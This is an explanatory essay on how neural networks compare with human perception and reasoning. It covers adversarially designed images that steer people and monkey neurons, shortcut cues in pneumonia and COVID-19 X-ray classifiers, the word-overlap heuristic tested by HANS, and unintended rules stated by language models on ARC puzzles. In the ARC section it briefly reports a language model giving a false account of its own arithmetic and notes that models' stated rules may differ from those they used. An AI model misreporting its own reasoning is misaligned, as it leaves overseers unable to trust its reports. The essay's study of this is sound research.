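Images made with robust networks also provide some of the best evidence that these networks share something with human vision. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs to change the label a ResNet-50 gave them. They then showed each image to people for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab, best described it.

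They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, and allowed sizes up to 30, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of size 30 shifts every pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255. This is much larger than the attacks that defeat standard networks and ten times the limit used in the network's own training. Random changes of this size hardly affect what people see.

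With changes designed using a robust network, about 90% of people's responses no longer named the original category. When the researchers aimed the changes at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size designed using a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. To be affected equally, people needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did.

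"Bird" is a reasonable answer for a photograph of a dog that has been altered enough to look like a bird, so it would be misleading to say that the people were fooled. The experiment shows that the features that raise a robust network's score for "bird" often look like a bird to people, which is not true of a standard network.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, did something similar with neurons in three macaques. On the first day, they recorded responses to natural images at about ten sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to predict those responses. They then used it to design nearly invisible changes to new photographs that should shift activity in a chosen direction,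 such as raising it at one site but not the others. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the altered photographs.

The activity moved in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average, and a site's whole normal range is roughly four. The intended effect was 2.6 times as large as the unintended one for single images, and 4.9 times as large when averaged over images. The network had predicted stronger and more precise control, but the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that it works differently from the monkey's brain. In a simulation that used units of the network itself in place of the monkey's brain, the imperfect fit to the recorded sites alone cut the precision about fivefold. The study did not test whether the changes affected what the monkeys perceived.

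Robust training appears to give networks this control over neurons' responses. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. The two networks predicted monkey neurons' responses to natural images almost equally well, but the robust network's images controlled the neurons much more precisely. So two networks can predict a brain equally well using different features. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* describes networks that cannot drive neurons with their own images but can still predict which images made by other networks will do so.

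### How partial agreement produces both results

Steering experiments and controversial stimuli select different parts of what a network has learned. Suppose a robust network's score for "bird" depends partly on wings, which people also use, and partly on a pattern that only this network uses. A program that changes an image to raise the score will tend to add both. People answer "bird" because of the wings, but the part of the change that adds the other pattern doesn't affect their answer. This may be one reason why people need a larger change than a second network does.

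Suppose the program must make this network answer "bird" and a second robust network answer "truck". Adding wings wouldn't help, because it would push both networks towards "bird". The program has to rely on patterns that only one of the networks uses. If people use neither network's patterns, their answer depends on whatever else is in the picture, and each network matches them about half the time. Reznik and colleagues likewise conclude that robust networks can share important sensitivities with people and still place the boundaries between categories differently.

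Part of the contrast may also come from the kind of adversarial training. The classifiers in Reznik and colleagues' study were trained against image changes that could move each pixel value only a limited amount. The networks that steered people and monkeys were trained mainly against changes with a limited total length, and Gaziv and colleagues found that networks with the first kind of training steered people much more weakly. Networks trained against changes of limited length might therefore have done better on the 1,008 images. They probably would not have closed the gap, since Golan and colleagues tested both kinds of network in their CIFAR-10 experiment and neither predicted people's judgements as well as other people did.

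## Shortcuts in chest X-ray diagnosis and sentence inference

Adversarial training protects a network against deliberate changes to its inputs. Networks also fail on ordinary inputs when a cue that predicted the answer in the training data stops predicting it. For example, a network that relies on grass to recognise cows can miss a cow on a beach. Two kinds of failure are especially well documented. Some networks diagnosed pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from, and others judged whether one sentence implies another by looking for shared words.

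### What counts as a shortcut

In their 2020 account of shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which examples they work on. Most rules a network could adopt fail even on its training examples. Some fit the training examples but fail on new ones from the same source. Shortcuts such as the grass rule also work on those new examples, but only the intended rule works on out-of-distribution tests too. Which rule is intended depends on what people want from the system, so texture is a shortcut only if they want a network to recognise cats by their shape.

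In this account, shortcuts come partly from training that rewards a network only for telling categories apart, and partly from regularities in the data. One network labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". Larger datasets do not solve the problem, because they usually contain the same regularities.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, turn the idea into a formula. It compares a network's answers on pairs of inputs. Suppose the network may be relying on cue A when it should rely on cue B. Each pair scores 1 if the network gives both inputs the same answer and 0 if not, minus 1 if the correct answers are the same and 0 if not. Then

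S(A) = average score over pairs that differ in A but agree in B

S(B) = average score over pairs that agree in A but differ in B

shortcut bias = (S(B) − S(A)) ÷ 2

A is a shortcut relative to B if the shortcut bias is positive. Let A be the background and B the animal. For a cow on grass and a cow on sand, the correct answers are the same but the grass rule's answers differ, so the pair's score is 0 − 1 = −1. For a cow and a camel that are both on grass, the correct answers differ but the grass rule's answers are the same, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is half the difference between these scores, which is (1 − (−1)) ÷ 2 = 1 for the grass rule. A perfect outline rule has a bias of 0. A network that changes its answer with the background in 30% of the same-animal pairs, and confuses the animals in 20% of the same-background pairs, has a bias of (0.2 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.25.

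The formula works well as a measure of reliance on a cue that has already been chosen, but it is too broad as a definition of a shortcut. Li and colleagues prove that every network that makes some mistakes has a shortcut, because the network's own answers can usually serve as cue A, and the network agrees with those perfectly. The formula also does not require a shortcut to be easy to learn or to pass an in-distribution test, although Li and colleagues describe shortcuts that way. To define a shortcut, the formula needs the requirement from Geirhos and colleagues as well.

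### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They chose a network design that allowed comparison with a 2017 paper by Rajpurkar and colleagues, who claimed "radiologist-level" detection in its title. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

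The table gives each network's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. None of the test X-rays were used in training.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
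| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, well above its score at either hospital alone. The pooled score can be higher because nearly three-quarters of the pairs compared in the test consist of a pneumonia X-ray from Mount Sinai and a pneumonia-free one from the NIH, and a model can get those pairs right just by telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ranked X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, scored 0.861.

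Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from the NIH and Mount Sinai. They then mapped which parts of the image counted as evidence for the NIH. The metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right was especially influential, but the network did not need it. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suspect this is because the hospitals take, process or compress their images differently.

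This shows that an X-ray contains information about which hospital it came from, but it doesn't show whether the pneumonia networks used that information. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of these cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
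|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from did not predict pneumonia, the network did equally well inside and outside the training hospitals. The more the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on new X-rays from the same hospitals and the worse it scored on X-rays from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is uncertain, but the results for all four unbalanced sets changed in the same direction. If a network matched a radiologist's AUC on X-rays from the training hospitals, that would therefore be poor evidence that it diagnoses the way radiologists do.

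On the natural data, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, 0.815. It had presumably learned something about pneumonia too, though less than the pooled test suggested.

Training and testing at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with light and dark reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

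If a network relies on such cues, preventing it from using them should help it on X-rays from other hospitals. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a classifier to give answers that do not depend on whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from the front or the back. It did better than a standard classifier on X-rays from outside hospitals.

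### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately on chest X-rays. Many of these groups had collected the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another, so every systematic difference between the sources also predicted the diagnosis.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this set-up with 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. The resulting networks did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, where positives and negatives came from one region, also did much worse on the other collection. Using simpler networks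 did not solve the problem, and neither did counting an X-ray as positive only when a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The same happens with CT scans. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to find out which cues the networks relied on. The first was saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left–right markers, arrows from published figures, the image edges and the diaphragm.

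They then trained a separate network to turn negative X-rays into images that resembled the positive collection, and vice versa. This network clouded or cleared the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.

Saliency maps and generated images only suggest causes, so DeGrave and colleagues also edited X-rays directly. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by a factor of about a million and lowered them for the positive one by a factor of nearly 300. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the odds by a factor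 of about 700. These are single examples, but they show that the markers and the patient's position affected the network's predictions.

Some of these cues also work in other hospitals. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, and differences in patient positioning appeared in both collections. Some of the performance that remained in Spain may therefore have had nothing to do with the lungs. When the journal version came out in 2021, DeGrave described a system that judges an elderly patient more likely to be infected, and called such a shortcut "not wrong per se" in Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*. Wherever older patients are infected more often, a rule based on age would pass the out-of-distribution test, so strictly it would not be a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. Good performance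 in a new hospital is better evidence than good performance in the old one, but it can still come from a different mechanism than the radiologist's.

### Word overlap in sentence inference

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI, the standard training collection at the time, had about 393,000 such pairs. After training on them, Google's language model BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set, while people recruited online scored 92% on a sample.

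McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks were using a simple rule that the first sentence implies the second if it contains every word of the second. The rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it also predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies the same thing, which is false. In MNLI, the rule gave the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261. Of the 261, 133 had a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a network could handle them with a separate rule about the word "not" and keep the overlap rule.

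McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from 30,000 generated sentence pairs, covering the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it:

| The first sentence implies... | A pair on which the rule fails |
|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
| any unbroken string of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
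| any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

The rule gives the right answer for only half of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three earlier networks, all trained on MNLI. All four almost always answered correctly when the rule was right, but when it was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would give near 50% on both halves, so these scores suggest that the networks consistently followed a wrong rule. BERT was right on 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist → The actor saw the doctor", but on none of those that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer → The lawyer called the judge".

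BERT probably had the knowledge it needed. Other researchers had shown that it could tell the subject of a sentence from its object, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that MNLI had not taught it to use this when judging whether one sentence implies another. When they enlarged the training data by about 8% with 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, all the networks except one that ignores word order did very well on HANS. BERT's MNLI accuracy hardly changed (84.4% against 84.1%). Some of the improvement was limited to the kinds of pairs they had added. When they left out pairs in which a passive sentence implies the second sentence, but kept pairs in which it doesn't, BERT got every pair of the omitted kind wrong, probably because it had learned that passive sentences never imply anything.

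Later evidence is less direct. In *UNMASK* (2026), a version of BERT with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. A new method for finding and counteracting shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54.3%, plus or minus 19 points, so how much it helps is uncertain. BERT is an old model, and this result is better evidence about MNLI than about current systems.

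New sentence-inference datasets still allow shortcuts. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test built around Southeast Asian cultures, a program that looked only at word overlap scored 57% on the unfiltered pairs and 40% on a hard set with many of the easy cases removed. Random guessing among the three possible answers would score about a third.

Larger language models may use overlap too. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such models tended to be less accurate on inference problems containing metaphors when the sentences shared fewer words. The paper suggests that high overlap may explain some of the models' strong scores. Accuracy was also lower on longer sentences, though, so length may be part of the cause. These results don't include HANS scores for the leading models of 2026, so it remains open whether those models still rely on the overlap rule. Even a high score would be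 hard to interpret, because HANS has been public since 2019 and newer models may have been trained on its sentences.

### Why networks choose shortcuts

The overlap rule failed on about a tenth of the MNLI pairs to which it applied, and a network that understood the sentences would have made fewer errors. Training is supposed to reduce errors, so it is puzzling that networks rely on the rule. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by distinguishing a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

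To vary a cue's reliability and availability separately, the researchers made artificial data. Each example was a list of 100 numbers containing two hidden cues. The core cue indicated the right label 90% of the time. The other cue was equally or less reliable, but they made it more available by multiplying its values by a constant, much as a bigger or more frequently repeated object is easier to find in a picture. They compared each network's reliance on the two cues with that of the best possible classifier for the same data.

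When both cues were 90% reliable, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less reliable, for example when it was 85% reliable and amplified 64 times. Deeper networks were more biased toward the amplified cue. Networks without nonlinear units can only add up weighted inputs, and they were much less biased.

For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off mathematically, with some approximations. Write a for a cue's amplification and μ for its predictivity, measured as the distance of each category's average from the midpoint, in standard deviations. A network with ReLU units, the commonest nonlinear kind, is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

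a₁ × μ₁ > a₂ × μ₂

A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 70% of the time has μ = 0.52. Suppose the weaker cue is amplified by a factor of three and the stronger one is not amplified. Multiplying μ by the amplification gives about 1.6 for the weaker cue and 1.3 for the stronger one, so the network leans towards the weaker cue. If the factor is two, the weaker cue's product falls to about 1.0 and the network leans towards the stronger cue. Amplification makes no difference in a purely linear network. The result predicts which cue the network prefers but not how strongly, which had to be measured in experiments.

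Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and ResNet-18 relied on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. They also used photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds. As the background became a better predictor of the type of bird, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, covering parts of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy, as expected if the background was easier to use than the bird.

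This explanation fits the X-ray and sentence examples, although nobody has measured availability there in the same way. Most regions of an X-ray contain enough information to identify the hospital, while signs of pneumonia may occupy a small part of the lungs. Detecting word overlap requires neither grammar nor word order. Li and colleagues found a similar order of learning with coloured digits, where a network learned the colour early in training and the digit only later.

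Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in networks trained on natural data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose as it became more strongly correlated with the label. Hermann and colleagues avoided this problem in their artificial data by setting the amplification before training. With natural data, explaining a network's choice of cue by the cue's availability can easily become circular unless researchers change that availability and observe the effect, as Hermann and colleagues did with the backgrounds.

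### People and animals use shortcuts too

If people also take shortcuts, finding one in a network might not show that the network differs from people. Geirhos and colleagues describe students who do well in multiple-choice exams by memorising facts without understanding them. They also describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart but were smelling the paint on the walls. The rat story comes from a colleague's recollection of an experiment from decades earlier.

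A better-documented case, from research on reading, involves the kind of error that HANS tests for. In 2001, Christianson and colleagues had people read the sentence "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic." The violin gathered dust, and nothing in the sentence implies that Jerry played it. Some participants still answered yes when asked whether Jerry played the violin. Like the networks, they accepted a statement whose words appear consecutively in the sentence.

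People do not seem to rely on this rule in general, though. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 95 people online, who were right on 75% of the pairs where the rule works and 77% of those where it fails. Three linguists who had not seen the test before averaged 97%. The online participants' mistakes were split about evenly between the two kinds of pair, while the networks' mistakes were almost all on pairs where the rule fails. Some of the sentences that misled people have a structure that is easy to misread at first. BERT failed on every simple swap of subject and object, a mistake that few readers would be likely to make.

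People also use context to recognise objects. They respond faster when an object appears in its usual surroundings, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that missing context affects people much less than it affects networks.

The X-ray case shows a further difference between doctors and the network. A doctor who knows that a third of the patients at Mount Sinai have pneumonia has good reason to suspect it more readily there, and radiologists normally interpret an X-ray together with the patient's history, so using the hospital as evidence can be reasonable. But a doctor who moved to Indiana would know that the old rate no longer applied and could discount it while still reading the lungs in the same way. The network learned a single score from images in which the hospital and the disease were correlated, and its training did not teach it which part of that score to drop.

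## Abstract puzzles solved by unintended rules

The X-ray and sentence networks learned their shortcuts from thousands of training examples, but a solver can also find a misleading pattern in only two or three. In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that each require the solver to discover a new rule. Some language models now score higher than the average person on these puzzles, which has encouraged claims that the models reason with the same abstractions as people.

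### ARC and ConceptARC

An ARC puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. Chollet tried to design puzzles requiring only knowledge that is close to innate in people, such as the ideas of an object, a number or one thing being inside another.

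Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour, such as 0 for black and 1 for blue. With this encoding, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a set of 100 puzzles at a low effort setting and 88% at a high one. People average 64% on a somewhat easier set.

In 2023 Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell made a simpler collection, ConceptARC, to test whether a solver has grasped particular concepts. It covers 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks.

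### Accuracy from digits and from pictures

Beger and colleagues gave the 480 tasks to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt per task and had to return an output grid and state the rule. The models received the grids either as digits or as pictures, and either could or could not write and run Python programs. The human answers came from the 2023 study, whose online participants saw pictures and drew their answers in an editor. The table shows the share of output grids that were exactly right at the medium effort setting.

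| Solver | Digits | Digits, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

With digits, o3 did slightly better than people. Claude scored 60.2%, or 72.5% if the scoring accepts grids that weren't in the requested format. With pictures, all three models did very badly. Python helped o3 most, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the grid.

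### The rules that models and people stated

A correct grid does not show which rule produced it, so Beger and colleagues also judged the stated rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it captured the puzzle designer's idea, unintended if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it did not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, each input grid contains several shapes, and the output is the same grid without the top and bottom shapes. One participant and Claude both stated this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number code of their colour, and remove the first two. Such a rule can fit by coincidence. For example, if four shapes of equal size are in a column, coloured blue, yellow, cyan and green from top to bottom, their codes are 1, 4, 8 and 3, so the two lowest codes belong to the top and bottom shapes. If blue and green were in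 the middle, the rule would remove the wrong shapes. Gemini's rule fitted all the examples, but its answer to the test grid was wrong. A person looking at the picture could not have made this mistake, because the picture contains no codes.

Unintended rules can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that occur least often and return the one with the second-smallest code. In a row of blue, yellow and cyan, for example, the codes are 1, 4 and 8, so this rule would return yellow, which is also the middle colour. Claude's answer to the test grid was correct.

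The next table covers only correct grids and shows how the researchers classified the rules given with them. The models worked from digits and could use Python.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 9% for people. Beger and colleagues give the human figure as about 7% because their total includes the 19% of human rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. The table excludes those rules.

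Unintended rules had other sources besides colour codes. For puzzles about which shape lies at the bottom of an overlapping stack, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which happened to work in the examples. When models worked from digits, 71% of their rules that fitted the examples in this group of puzzles were unintended. People more often described their rules in terms of objects and shapes, while models more often referred to cells, rows and values.

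### Competence in text and in pictures

A rough measure of competence on these puzzles is how often a model stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The next table compares this with accuracy for models that could use Python. The figures for digits come from multiplying published percentages, and the figures for pictures are as published.

| Model and input | Correct grid | Intended rule |
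|---|---|---|
| o3, digits | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, digits | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, digits | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, pictures | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the grids are written as digits, accuracy overstates the competence of o3 and Gemini by 14 to 18 points, because an unintended rule often gives the same grid as the intended one. Claude's accuracy is close to its competence, because it stated the intended rule in 30% of the tasks it got wrong, and these cases roughly offset the correct grids for which it stated other rules.

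When the puzzles were presented as pictures, accuracy understated the competence of all three models. They often gave the right idea but the wrong grid, because they misread the size of the grid, the exact position of a shape or a colour. The researchers found signs of such misperception in 49% of o3's picture answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

Producing the grid is also a separate difficulty, even with digits. On puzzles that require removing stray cells from a pattern, o3 got 47% of grids right and people 89%. On puzzles that require counting, where the output is often a single short row, o3 got 80% and people 61%. People could copy the input grid with a button and change a few cells, whereas a model has to write out every cell. The answer format may explain some of the gap on the removal puzzles.

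### How far to trust the stated rules

Classifying rules by hand requires interpretation, so Beger and colleagues had a second person review each classification, and four people independently classified a sample of 192 rules. On average, pairs of judges agreed on 85% of the sample, and their agreement score was 0.70 after correcting for chance. This is enough to support a difference between 9% and 27%, but not small differences between models.

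A bigger problem is that the 2023 study collected people's rules only for tasks they solved, so nobody knows how often people grasped the intended idea but drew the wrong grid. Across all 480 tasks, people stated the intended rule at least 54% of the time (74% of the 73% they solved, counting unclear rules as not intended). That minimum is no higher than o3's 57%, but the true human figure could be far higher. The evidence that people rely more on intended ideas therefore comes only from solved tasks.

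A model's stated rule may also not be the rule it used. The researchers found that the stated rule described the accompanying grid in 92–98% of cases with digits. This is useful evidence when the grid is wrong, because a wrong grid is unlikely to match an odd rule by coincidence. It is weaker evidence when the grid is right, since the intended rule and an unintended one would both describe it. A model could find the answer one way and describe another, and researchers have found a language model giving a false account of its own arithmetic.

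The same model can also give different rules on different attempts. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 tasks three times, overall rates hardly changed, but the rule was classified the same way all three times in only about 55% of cases. So the colour-code rule is something Gemini sometimes uses, rather than a fixed strategy for that puzzle.

People might also use number codes if they saw digits instead of pictures, as the researchers acknowledge, and nobody has tested this. But a further experiment, which does not rely on the models' own explanations, supports the idea that models depend on the digits. The researchers replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "@" for 3, and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. The rule of each puzzle stayed the same, but in two runs on the public evaluation puzzles of the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, accuracy fell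 from 77.2% to 63.2% and from 80.8% to 67.1%. The drop may come from familiarity with digit grids in training rather than from rules about number order, but either way the score depends on a feature that should be irrelevant.

### Unintended rules in people

People also infer wrong rules, and different people often infer the same one. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, who solved 80–90% of them with up to three attempts at each. Their wrong answers were often identical, which suggests that they misread the puzzles in the same way rather than being careless.

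In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct such misreadings for both people and models. They started with a short program that carries out the correct rule. A language model proposed small edits to it, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it exactly or nearly reproduced an observed wrong answer. This worked for 49% of the human errors and for 51–63% of the errors of two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

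In the reconstructed errors, both people and models tended towards rules that were simpler than the correct one and fitted only some of the examples. The most common error in both was basing a decision on the wrong property, which accounted for 45% of the reconstructed human errors and 43–64% of the models' errors on a smaller set of puzzles. In one puzzle, for example, the solver should colour the odd shape red and the others blue. Many people instead coloured the rightmost shape red, which works in the first two examples but fails in the third.

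But different puzzles were difficult for people and for models. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's and models' success rates was only 0.30–0.34, compared with 0.49–0.82 between models. Qwen3.5-27B solved 81% of these puzzles, and people solved 60%.

The method cannot prove that anyone followed a particular program. LeGris and colleagues tested it on 148 errors they had created, and it found the exact program behind the error in only about two-thirds of cases. In most of the others it found a different program that gave the same answer.

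### ConceptARC-100

One or a few test grids are a weak check on whether a solver has the right rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts. They used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. Models are also less likely to have seen these puzzles in training than the original ones, which have been public since 2023.

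Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open language models tested, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.2% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. The share with all ten correct would have been close to 63% if the model had either inferred each rule fully or missed it completely, and about 1% if its errors had been independent of the puzzle. The result lies between the two, as one would expect from a mixture of sound rules, partial rules and errors in writing out the grid.

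Some puzzles might have been unsolvable, although the researchers reviewed them all by hand and, for 68.9% of them, at least one model solved all ten grids. No people took the test, so there is no human score to compare with the 23.2%. Even someone who knew the rule and got 95% of grids right would complete all ten in only about 60% of puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal values just after it had read the third example in a puzzle. Each generated puzzle combines a scene, a way of choosing which objects to change, and an operation such as recolouring or moving them. The researchers measured how often a puzzle's values were closer to those of a puzzle with the same label, such as the same operation, than to those of a puzzle with a different one. Chance is 50%. In the layer where the operation mattered most, the rate was 73.4% for operation, 64.5% for concept,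 62.5% for scene and 57.7% for the way of choosing objects. So the values for "recolour the objects inside the box" tended to be closer to those for "recolour the objects above the line" than to those for "remove the objects inside the box". Matching the puzzles for visual similarity lowered the rate for operation only to 71.6%.

This grouping does not show that the model processes the puzzles differently from people, because nobody has measured how people would group them. Half of the 16 concepts are operations, such as copying or counting. The researchers also describe the result as correlational, since they did not test whether changing the model's internal values changed its answers. The grouping does fit the coded rules, though. Relations such as "inside" and "above" determine which objects to change, and the internal values reflected these relations least.

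### Scores in late 2026 and the rules of newer models

The original benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, no longer separates the leading models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, and it scores solvers on how efficiently they play. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level's score is the square of a ratio, the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the model needed, with a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%. People solved every game, but all the leading models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In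 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when run in the benchmark organisers' standard software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The software around a model strongly affects its score. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% in a different set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history.

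None of these scores shows what rules the models used. The closest study of newer models is by Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models on the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, a model had to use the rule in five ways:

- write it as a program
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair
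- repair a faulty pair
- work back from an output to a possible input

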